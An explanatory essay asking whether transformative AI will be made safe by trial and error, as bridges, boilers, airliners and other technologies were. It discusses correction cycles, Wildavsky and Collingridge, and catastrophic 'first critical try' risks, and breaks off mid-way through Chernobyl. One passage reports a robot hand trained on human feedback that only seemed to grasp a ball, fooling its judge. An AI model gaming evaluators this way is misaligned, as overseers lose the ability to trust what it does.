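# Whether transformative AI will follow the iterative trial-and-error pattern of earlier technologies

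## What the question means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Most earlier technologies became useful and safe through trial and error, as people built them, saw what went wrong and changed the design. Some people who study AI expect transformative AI to develop in the same way. Others think it may advance too fast, fail too badly, or fail in ways too hard to see, for anyone to correct it in time.

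London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, is an example of the usual trial-and-error pattern. It opened on 10 June 2000, and up to 100,000 people crossed it that day. When the crowds were thickest, the deck swayed so much that people had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades. The bridge closed two days later. Arup, the engineering firm behind the design, tested people walking on moving surfaces in two university laboratories, then sent a crowd of 100 over the bridge itself. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, written for Ingenia by Arup engineers Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith, reports that the average sideways push from each pedestrian rises in proportion to the sideways speed of the deck, so swaying causes more swaying. Arup installed 37 viscous dampers, which reduce motion much as a car's shock absorbers do. About 2,000 people walked across as a test in January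 2002, according to ENR's *New Explanation Given for London's Wobbling Millennium Bridge After Two Decades*, and the bridge reopened in February.

### Trial and error and the correction cycle

In trial and error, people try something, notice a fault, diagnose it, change the design or the rules, and repeat the cycle with the altered version.

Changing the rules for using a technology can be enough to correct a problem. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, describes how beekeepers noticed damage to their bees soon after farmers took up inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting and sprayed it as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s farm advisers were telling orchardists to wait until the trees had finished blossoming before spraying, and the orchardists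 quickly complied.

The correction cycle is the time from a fault's first appearance to the use of a working remedy. In that time, people have to notice the fault, diagnose it, fix it and spread the fix. The cycle took twenty months for the Millennium Bridge, but far longer for footbridges in general. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) reports at least 30 bridges that have swayed sideways under walkers, with a detailed report from Germany as early as 1972. A large road bridge in Auckland swayed this way under a crowd of demonstrators in 1975. Few of these cases were published, so practising engineers did not know of them and kept designing bridges without checking for the effect.

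Engineers can also fix a problem before they fully understand its cause. The popular explanation for the swaying of London's Millennium Bridge was that pedestrians fell into step with one another. Belykh and colleagues argue that any stepping in time was a result of the sway, and that walkers with no coordination can start it. By the time they made this argument, the dampers had been working for almost twenty years. Arup had measured how much damping the crowd removed and added more than that, which was the right fix under either explanation.

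### Transformative AI

The definition comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Because a comparison with the industrial revolution leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed test. AI would probably count as transformative if it met any one of these descriptions:

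- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- It could do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It was itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as a system of surveillance or autonomous weapons.

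Transformative AI need not be conscious or match every human ability. The term is therefore broader than "artificial general intelligence", which means a machine able to perform any intellectual task a person can, and "superintelligence", which means an intellect far beyond humans in virtually every field. An AI that was superhuman only at devising and testing scientific hypotheses might qualify.

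The bar for transformative AI is nonetheless very high, and people tend to miss this. *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reported that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it. Business consultants already used the language of transformation for changes inside companies. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) judged that the effects visible by then, including mass surveillance that might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments, fell far short of the industrial-revolution standard.

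Transformative AI therefore differs from today's systems in the size of its consequences. In 2016, Karnofsky could also distinguish it by ability, since no system then came near to doing broad research unaided. The systems of 2026 are far more capable, so that distinction is less clear, but they have not yet caused a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. Engineers know the day a bridge opens, but under a definition based on consequences, AI developers may not know which release, or which use of an old release, will bring about such a transition.

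### Three questions in one

"Will AI develop like earlier technologies?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether AI capabilities will advance in small steps or in jumps. A jump, called a discontinuity, is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate.

The question is also about how quickly AI comes into use. A new method (invention) has to become a product (innovation), and the product has to spread through the economy (diffusion). If it spreads slowly, people and institutions have time to adapt even to a startling invention. This point is central to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case in "AI as Normal Technology".

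The remaining question is whether AI's failures will be survivable, visible, and early enough to correct. Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that humanity cannot approach risks to its survival by trial and error. Later writers speak of a "first critical try", meaning a use of the technology in which failure would prevent any further attempt.

Progress can be perfectly smooth and still be too fast for people to correct faults in time. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every D months, without jumps, and finding and fixing a fault takes C months. By the time the remedy is in use, capability has grown by a factor of 2^(C/D). For the Millennium Bridge, C was twenty months. If AI capability doubles every ten years, it grows by about 12 percent over twenty months, and the remedy still fits the systems people are using. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 32, and the remedy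 was designed for much weaker systems than the current ones. The remedy might still work on the stronger systems, but that is a separate question from speed.

Smooth growth in a cause does not guarantee smooth growth in its effects, either. The bridge is again a simple example. It has some natural damping, c, which makes any sway die away. Belykh and colleagues write the damping with N people on board as c + Nσ, where σ is the average contribution of one walker. Over a wide range of conditions σ is negative, so each person removes a little damping. At N = −c/σ no damping is left, and beyond that number any small sway grows exponentially. If the bridge starts with 100 units of damping and each walker removes one, the ninetieth walker makes no noticeable difference, but the hundred-and-first sets off the instability. Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith wrote in Ingenia that good behaviour under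 lighter crowds is no guide to what happens once the number of users reaches the critical value. It is an open question whether AI systems have such thresholds, but a steady curve of capability would not rule them out.

A technology's harms can go uncorrected for decades even if it changes slowly and spreads gradually. This happened with leaded petrol because its harm took so long to show. Conversely, people may have ample time to study an abrupt advance if it stays in a laboratory for years.

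### Four conditions

Trial and error works when four conditions hold. The later sections test them against the evidence.

1. Failures are survivable. After the worst of them, people are still there, and still enough in control, to try again.
2. People notice the failures, and recognise them as failures.
3. The lessons carry over to the next version of the technology.
4. The correction cycle is shorter than the time in which the technology changes beyond recognition.

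Morone and Woodhouse began their research expecting modern environmental hazards to violate the first two conditions. An error with a chemical can affect the whole globe, and some damage is nearly permanent, such as a polluted aquifer that may take centuries to recover. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and regulators could not monitor all of the more than sixty thousand chemicals in commercial use. But they found that trial and error had worked better for pesticides than they had thought possible, because the long delays slowed learning without stopping it. The conditions are matters of degree, so a technology that only partly meets one of them may still be managed by trial and error, though with some harm.

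People can also break the second condition by accident. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, the dashboard looks better, and the customers' software fails silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI, has the same defect, because people rate what a system does and training favours whatever they rate highly, including behaviour whose faults they overlook. In one case, a robot hand trained this way hovered in front of a ball and seemed to the human judge to be grasping it.

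A commenter on the essay objected that Wentworth treats the design loop as either working or failing, when the same training may remove some faults and conceal others. The question is then whether the net result is safe enough. That seems logically right, and it makes much of the dispute a factual one about how many faults escape the people looking for them. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the easily visible faults anyway, so safety researchers should work on the rest.

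People also partly shape these conditions. Replying to Wentworth, Beren (2022) argues in *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* that what people do before very capable AI arrives can strongly affect whether iteration works. He adds that long chains of reasoning go wrong without contact with experience, so planning everything in advance is not a safe substitute. The US National Institutes of Health acted on a similar idea in the 1970s, when biologists began splicing genes. It first required containment meant to make an escaped organism unlikely to survive, then relaxed the rules as experience accumulated.

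Such precautions take resources, and it is hard to know how much to commit to them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980 as the "dilemma of control". While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Cars in 1908 were easy to redesign, but nobody then could foresee the smog. By the time the harms are plain, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake can be found quickly and cheaply and does little damage before someone undoes it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) notes that he also advised keeping several technical options open to avoid depending on any one of them.

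Croy (1996) objects in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that keeping a technology correctable takes money and time, and nobody can judge how much of either is worth spending without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out such predictions. Croy thinks they are possible to some degree for most technologies, and that people should find out to what degree. For AI, that means asking in advance how far the four conditions are likely to hold, even though the answer will be rough.

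### A dispute about how to read history

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) claims that disputes over AI's future are largely disputes over how to read the history of technology, and that technical facts about AI settle less than the participants suppose. Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. The two sides disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how long a stretch of history can support a prediction, and whether technological progress accelerates, holds steady or runs into ever more bottlenecks.

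Their best evidence is that opponents draw opposite conclusions from the same record. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took much of the data for his forecast of runaway progress from Theodore Modis, who became one of his most persistent critics. Kurzweil sees an exponential curve in the data, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. Kurzweil also treats the microchip's long exponential improvement as the template for technology in general, but some economists cite the end of that trend as a sign that new ideas are getting harder to find.

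Forecasts based on past technological trends have predicted both too much growth and too little. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 percent, a figure he called notional. Fisher and Severini put American adoption at about 92 percent and still rising.

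Fisher and Severini conclude that the underlying questions are not open to scientific proof and may never be fully answerable. That is hard to dispute for laws that are supposed to run from the Big Bang to the present, but it is too pessimistic for the narrower questions here. Counts of internet users showed that Modis's forecast was wrong, and people can likewise count the months between the discovery of a fault in an AI system and its repair. Counting cannot settle which past technologies AI most resembles, however, and much of the answer depends on that choice.

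No single kind of evidence is enough to answer this question. Case histories show in detail how correction succeeded or failed, but whoever writes them chooses the cases, which can bias the conclusions. Statistics on many technologies reduce that bias, but they mostly track cost and performance and include little about failures. Measurements of AI are direct, but they cover only a few years and systems that are not yet transformative. Models can project further ahead, but only by assuming things nobody has observed. A conclusion supported by several of these kinds of evidence deserves more trust than one based on a favourite analogy.

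The reading people choose may also affect the outcome. Fisher and Severini point out that those who believe human-level AI is inevitable have a strong incentive to get there first, and that this belief can help bring it about. A company or government racing to be first has less time to look for faults before it releases its next system, which bears directly on the fourth condition.

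## Case histories: technologies made safe by learning from accidents

Early steam boilers and jet airliners killed many people, and both became much safer because people studied the accidents. Americans took about a century to bring boiler explosions under control. British investigators found the fault in the first jet airliner less than three months after it was permanently grounded.

### Steam boilers

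A boiler heats water in a closed metal vessel. If the metal gives way, the water flashes into steam and blows the vessel apart. *Steam: Its Generation and Use*, a nineteenth-century engineering handbook, cites an estimate that a plain cylindrical boiler at 100 pounds per square inch holds enough energy to throw itself three and a half miles into the air.

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion came less than a decade later, during a trial run on the Ohio River, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future of an Explosion*. Between 1816 and 1848 steamboat explosions killed an estimated 3,270 people in the United States.

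Most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. Crews kept the fires burning during stops to avoid the delay of raising steam again. But the engine's main shaft drove the pump that supplied the boilers with water, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. River engineers, some of whom had trained for only three months, knew that explosions tended to happen when the boiler water was low, but did not know why.

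Congress reacted to one disaster at a time. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about 60 people, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. The institute's team ran experiments from 1831 to 1836, including blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the popular theory that boilers explode because the water in them splits into hydrogen and oxygen, and showed that a boiler can burst without any sudden rise in pressure. The institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from it in a printing of 10,000.

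The steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people, and Congress passed its first boiler act that year. The act required inspectors to examine boilers twice a year but gave them no criteria, and they were paid in $5 fees by the owners whose boats they examined. A much stricter act in 1852 required government inspectors to test each passenger boat's boilers every year by filling them with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. It also allowed them to license engineers and required owners to fit a safety valve in a locked case so that crews could not tamper with it.

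Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compared explosions and deaths on the Mississippi and its tributaries with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. Averaging their yearly figures gives these rates:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–31 | 48 | 344 |
| 1832–38 | 21 | 228 |
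| 1839–45 | 10 | 78 |
| 1846–52 | 8 | 98 |
| 1853–60 | 2 | 28 |

The explosion rate had already fallen by more than 80 percent before the 1852 act took effect. To separate the acts' effects from this trend, Langlois and colleagues modelled the logarithm of the explosion rate as a steady change over time, adjusted for the age and crowding of the boats, plus a step after each act. They found no significant step for 1838. The step for 1852 was −1.05, which means that the explosion rate fell to e^(−1.05), or about 35 percent, of what the trend predicted. They projected that if the decline had continued without the act, the rate would have reached its actual 1853 level in about 1864, so the act brought the improvement forward by roughly a decade.

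Boatbuilders and mechanics probably produced much of the earlier decline through small changes. They replaced cast-iron boiler ends with wrought iron, fitted glass gauges that showed the water level, and added a separate pump, called the "doctor", that kept feeding the boilers while the boat was docked. Several of these changes became common around 1850, so they may account for some of the act's apparent effect. Langlois and colleagues tested this by moving the step to 1848 and to 1850. They found no significant effect at either date, which favours the act as the cause. The engines changed little after the late 1830s, so lessons from one boat applied to the next.

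Boilers on land came under control much later. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began inspecting them in the 1860s, and Design World credits it with setting high standards. Yet Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported Hartford's count of 170 boiler explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people. In 1887 there were 198 explosions. Industry was installing more boilers, so the risk from each one may have fallen. But owners were also running them at higher pressures, typically 80 pounds per square inch in 1890, up from 30 in 1850, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

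In March 1905 an old backup boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. The state published boiler rules in 1908. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 and published a national code in 1915, as ASME's *Engineering History* recounts. The code grew from 114 pages in its first edition to more than 16,000 in the 2001 edition. Forty-nine states have since written parts of it into law. ASME calls the resulting safety record outstanding but gives no accident rates, so the evidence for factories is weaker than for steamboats.

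### The Comet and the safety of flying

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service on 2 May 1952. Exactly a year later, one broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, and all 43 people on board died. An Indian inquiry blamed either the storm or the pilot's handling of it. On 10 January 1954, another Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35.

According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the airlines withdrew their Comets while de Havilland modified every part its engineers could imagine as a cause. The engineers considered metal fatigue in the wings but not in the cabin. Comets began flying again on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the authorities grounded the fleet indefinitely. De Havilland's engineers were guessing at the cause, whereas Arup's engineers had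 measured the force they needed to counter on the Millennium Bridge.

Metal fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, each too small to break the metal by itself. A pressurised cabin takes such a load on every flight. Investigators simulated flights by putting a whole Comet fuselage in a tank and pumping water in and out of the cabin. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a rupture would not blow the fuselage apart as air would. This Comet had already made 1,230 real flights. In June 1954, after 1,830 simulated ones, the cabin tore open at the corner of a squarish window. Searchers then recovered the matching part of the Elba wreckage, from around two windows in the cabin roof, and it too showed fatigue.

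De Havilland tested the Comet for fatigue in 1953. The prototype cabin survived 16,000 pressure cycles, when the aircraft's planned life was only 10,000. But the company had earlier pressurised that same cabin to twice its working level, well beyond what the rules required, and the overload had made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had received this treatment. The Elba aircraft failed after 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft after about 900.

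Even a sound test would have given only a rough estimate of how long a Comet's cabin would last. Press Association's *Comet Inquiry* reported in November 1954 that a government scientist had agreed at the inquiry that the cabin in the tank lasted the equivalent of 9,000 flying hours. The Comet lost near Naples had flown about 2,700 hours.

From July 1956, British rules required manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a complete cabin that they had not already used for strength tests. De Havilland gave later Comets oval windows, which spread the stress. Boeing and other manufacturers designed their jets to be "fail-safe", with spare structure to carry the load if one part cracked. By 1963 de Havilland's next jet, the Trident, had completed 40,000 simulated flights in a water tank without any sign of fatigue, according to *Research and Testing* (1963). Fatigue still caused accidents. In 1988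 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage in flight.

| Step | Boilers | Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | First deadly explosion to first federal study: about 14 years | Elba to Naples: 3 months |
| Diagnose | Franklin Institute's experiments: about 6 years | Naples to the tank failure: under 3 months |
| Fix | Experiments to an effective act: 16 years | Tank failure to new test rules: 2 years |
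| Spread | Steamboat act to national code for other boilers: 63 years | New rules to the Trident's tests: 7 years |

One company built the Comet and a few airlines flew it, so the authorities could stop every flight at once, which helped the investigators. Boilers had many makers and owners, and nobody could have shut them all down. A developer can withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded.

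The Comet was one episode in a long improvement in air safety. *Study: Flying Keeps Getting Safer* (MIT News) reports 2024 results from Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, who calculated the chance of dying per passenger boarding. That risk has roughly halved every decade. Worldwide, there was one death for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, one for every 1.3 million in 1988–97 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22.

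Barnett and Reig Torra's series begins fourteen years after the Comet losses, so it cannot show what the lessons from those losses alone achieved. Barnett credits a mixture of better technology, training and regulators' work, but he and Reig Torra measured the trend without testing its causes. The benefits have also been uneven. In 2018–22, the death rate per boarding in the countries with the weakest records was 36.5 times that of the safest group. The trend also excludes roughly 4,760 deaths worldwide that they link to people catching Covid-19 on aircraft.

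### Failure after long success

Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, argued in *To Engineer Is Human* that engineering knowledge grows mainly through failure. Engineers learn from a collapse what not to do again, but they learn much less from a bridge that stands, because it may owe its survival to flawless steel or careful maintenance. If they copy the bridge, they learn only to repeat its design unchanged.

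In 1977, the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker examined 143 structural accidents and identified a series of major bridge failures: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and two box-girder bridges in 1970. According to the engineer Sean Brady's summary of their finding, each failure followed a run of success with an accepted type of design. As engineers extended the design, a factor that had mattered little in the early, smaller bridges came to determine whether the bridge stood.

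The Tacoma Narrows Bridge is a clear example of engineers forgetting a known danger. In the 1850s John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, knew that wind could destroy a suspension bridge with a flexible deck, so he stiffened his decks with trusses and extra cables. This worked so well that later designers stopped thinking about the danger and gradually removed the stiffening to make bridges more slender. The deck at Tacoma Narrows weighed less than a fifth as much per foot as that of the George Washington Bridge, completed nine years earlier. Several other slender bridges had already moved in the wind, but the designer either did not know of this or ignored it. The bridge collapsed in a wind of 42 miles per hour.

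A design's past success could reassure regulators too. The Dee bridge was the longest of its type, and the government inspector who approved it disliked the design. Petroski writes in American Scientist (2004) that the inspector virtually admitted passing it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working.

Sibly and Walker also noticed that the failures came about thirty years apart, and suggested that one generation of engineers might not be passing its knowledge to the next. They offered the interval only as a point for discussion. Petroski used it to predict a failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to its towers. No such bridge collapsed. He then counted the swaying footbridges of 1999 and 2000, including London's Millennium Bridge, as the next failures in the series, but left out the 2007 collapse of a Minneapolis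 road bridge because undersized steel plates had caused it. The thirty-year cycle has little support, because there are so few cases and so much freedom in choosing them.

The explanation of how success leads to failure is much more convincing, since it does not depend on the dates. But Sibly and Walker started from accidents, so they did not count the designs that engineers stretched without disaster. Cable-stayed bridges may be one such design. Their cables began to vibrate as the spans grew, and engineers kept adding dampers. Petroski thought the dampers might only be postponing a collapse.

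Their finding is relevant to the condition that lessons must carry over from one version of a technology to the next. A long record of safe use is good evidence about systems of the same kind and size, but weaker evidence about much larger ones. Rapid change may make lessons even less likely to carry over. Petroski (1995), in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, found that engineers seemed to heed past failures least during long periods of great technical change, as in bridge building between the 1840s and the 1930s.

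### Wildavsky's case for allowing errors

Some people concluded from accidents like these that nobody should use a technology until its makers have proved it safe. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that such a rule would make people less safe. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote just after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) pointed out that the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

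Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that because nobody can foresee all the effects of something new, banning trials that might go wrong in practice means banning nearly everything new. Existing dangers then go on killing people whom the new methods would have saved, and society loses the knowledge and wealth that would help it recover from surprises. Wildavsky called this ability to recover "resilience" and contrasted it with "anticipation", the attempt to prevent harm in advance. He preferred many small, independent trials, because then one failure does limited damage and everybody can learn from it.

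The history of steamboats partly supports his view. Their explosion rate fell steeply while the only law in force was ineffective, and much of the improvement came from the people who built and ran the boats. But the 1852 act then cut the rate by about two-thirds, mainly by anticipating failures. Its water test exposed weak boilers while the fire was out and no passengers were on board.

Wildavsky set limits on his own argument. According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, he accepted that anticipation is better when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If either was missing, he favoured resilience. In his 1979 letter, he also allowed for guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe,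 people would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

These limits conflict when a danger is both hard to predict and impossible to recover from. Resilience is the better strategy by the test of prediction and knowledge, but it is no use after a disaster that leaves nobody able to respond. Some people fear that transformative AI could be such a danger.

The main objection to Wildavsky is that he assumes people survive their errors. Short raised it about the environment, warning that damage to the biosphere might be nearing a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. Suppose, for example, that the first trial of a technology carries a 10 percent chance of an unrecoverable disaster, and experience halves the risk at each later trial. The total chance of disaster is then about 19 percent, and more than half of that comes from the first trial, before there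 is any experience to learn from.

Short also doubted that companies' short-term interests lead them to the kind of trial and error that improves safety, and noted that the people harmed by an error are often not those who made it. Wildavsky had argued that because society has grown safer, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that public health improved partly because governments monitored it, which is a form of anticipation. Katzman (1988), a more sympathetic reviewer, agreed that wealth has made people healthier on average but doubted that more wealth always improves health, since Utah was poorer than Nevada but its people lived much longer.

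Testing can supply some of the knowledge Wildavsky wanted without exposing the public to the error. The Franklin Institute's quarry and the Comet's water tank let people study dangerous failures where they could hurt nobody. Morone and Woodhouse found that American regulators often used tests this way instead of simply waiting for experience. De Havilland's misleading result shows the method's main weakness, which is that the thing tested may differ from the thing in use in a way nobody has noticed.

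### The selection problem

A single case history can show how something can happen. The Comet airliner showed that a demanding test can hide a fault, and one neglected report showed that a correct diagnosis can go unused for years. But case histories are poor evidence of how often such things happen, because writers choose cases that are dramatic, well documented and complete.

A more serious bias affects technologies that could destroy civilisation. Boiler explosions and air crashes could never have killed everyone who might write their history, but a nuclear war might have left no one to do so. If a technology had an even chance of ending civilisation, any historian who studied it afterwards would still find that civilisation had survived. We can therefore infer little from survival alone about how great the danger was. Near misses and smaller failures are more informative, since people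 live to record them.

Morone and Woodhouse faced a milder version of this problem when they asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They considered that the country might have been lucky, that some harms might not yet have appeared, or that people had escaped each danger without learning anything useful for the next. They explored a fourth possibility, that deliberate precautions had worked, and found sensible strategies in all five areas they studied. But finding precautions does not rule out luck. The choice of country also matters, since a chemical leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people in 1984.

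## Case histories: technologies where the first failure was too costly or came too late

After boiler explosions and air crashes, people were still alive to see what had happened and examine the wreckage. With some other technologies, people lacked one of those advantages. Physicists in 1945 had to rule out a failure that would have killed everyone, and engineers have lost spacecraft they could no longer reach. Lead in petrol poisoned people for decades before governments removed it. The designers of the Chernobyl reactor knew of a dangerous fault before the accident but had not fixed it.

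These cases show how trial and error can fail. In some of them, people found a safer way to learn than waiting for a disaster. Because the cases were hand-picked as exceptions, they cannot show how likely AI is to be another.

### Trinity and Castle Bravo

American scientists set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. While developing the bomb, some of them had asked whether its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If this fusion heated the neighbouring air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk.

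The physicists could not safely test whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, so they calculated. Fusing nuclei add heat to the air, while hot electrons lose heat by giving off radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the air gains heat faster than it loses it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so the physicists assumed that they would react nearly every time they collided. Even then, three Manhattan Project scientists explained in a 1946 report quoted by Inside Science, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could produce those.

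That report came a year after the test. Earlier calculations had persuaded the physicists to go ahead, but the flash at Trinity lasted longer than James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, had expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory strengthened the conclusion by calculating that igniting the oceans would require seawater with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

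The same community of experts badly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Clark (2001) recalls in a mailing-list post that the designers hoped for 5 megatons and got more than 15. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. But the explosion's fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, producing much more tritium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

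To predict Bravo's yield, the designers had to include every important reaction at roughly the right rate, so one omission was enough to make the prediction wrong. The atmosphere calculation had more room for error because it needed only an upper limit on the heating and used pessimistic assumptions. But an upper limit covers only the processes that somebody has thought of. The 1946 report acknowledged that some less simple kind of burning might be possible, and called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

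Trinity is therefore an example of people handling a possible critical try with theory alone. They relied on physics that was already well understood, and they could assess the danger by comparing two quantities. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for the behaviour of an advanced AI system.

### Spacecraft beyond repair

Engineers cannot visit a space probe after launch, so they try to build one they can correct from a distance. NASA designed the Viking 1 lander, which reached Mars in 1976, to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 controllers sent an update to improve how the lander charged its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and attempts to guess where the antenna was pointing failed.

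NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars and begin its main work. Propellant vapours most likely leaked past valves during the long flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the probe prepared to fire its engine. Tests on Earth had not reproduced eleven months in weightlessness. Unlike the Comet's investigators, who could recover wreckage from the sea, the Mars Observer team had none to examine, so its diagnosis remained a best guess.

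Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses both probes as analogies for advanced AI, an argument examined in a later section. The two losses are good evidence that a correction system can itself fail, and that skilled engineers often miss something when they have only one attempt. But neither launch was a critical try, because each loss was final only for that spacecraft and the space programme could try again. Viking 1 had already worked for six years on a mission planned to last 90 days. NASA put copies of several Mars Observer instruments on a later probe, Mars Global Surveyor, which reached Mars in 1997 and worked for nine years.

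### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound made car engines run more smoothly, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. Lead from the exhaust accumulated in people's bodies and impaired children's mental development. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, so the correction took almost a century.

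In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth uses leaded petrol as an example of a product with a fault that designers could not have found in a laboratory. A test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal it, and in effect the public became that test. He suggests that an AI system could do comparable damage by slowly making people more stupid or aggressive. He does not think this especially likely, but it would be harder to notice than a disaster that killed people.

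Slow feedback only partly explains what happened with lead. Doctors had known for centuries that it was poisonous, and in 1924 it killed several workers who were making the additive. But nobody could yet show that the small amounts in exhaust fumes harmed the public. The authorities let sales continue without that proof, and the companies selling the additive had little reason to look for it. A rule that put the burden of proof on the sellers could have shortened the cycle, even with the science of the 1920s.

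Scientists can sometimes find a slow fault before it does most of its damage. Morone and Woodhouse give the example of fluorocarbons, which manufacturers had used in refrigerators since the 1930s because they were neither toxic nor flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

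Other researchers checked the steps of this theory separately. Using weather balloons, they found fluorocarbons high in the stratosphere in the predicted amounts, disappearing at the predicted rate higher up. In laboratories, they split the molecules with ultraviolet lamps, which released chlorine. The United States then banned most fluorocarbon aerosols without waiting for direct evidence of harm.

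In 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which cut worldwide production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Morone and Woodhouse had thought that countries needed to act together on ozone but probably would not. Their doubts about global warming have held up better. They expected action to be harder there because fossil fuels were central to modern economies and some regions might gain from a warmer climate.

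### Chernobyl

People had noticed a fault in the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine and left it in place before the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to keep the nuclear reaction going and water to carry away the heat. Water also absorbs some of the neutrons that sustain the reaction. If the water boils, the steam absorbs fewer neutrons, so the power rises and boils more water. *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, published by the Los Angeles Times in August 1986, reported that analysts saw this effect as decisive in turning a series of operators' blunders into a disaster.

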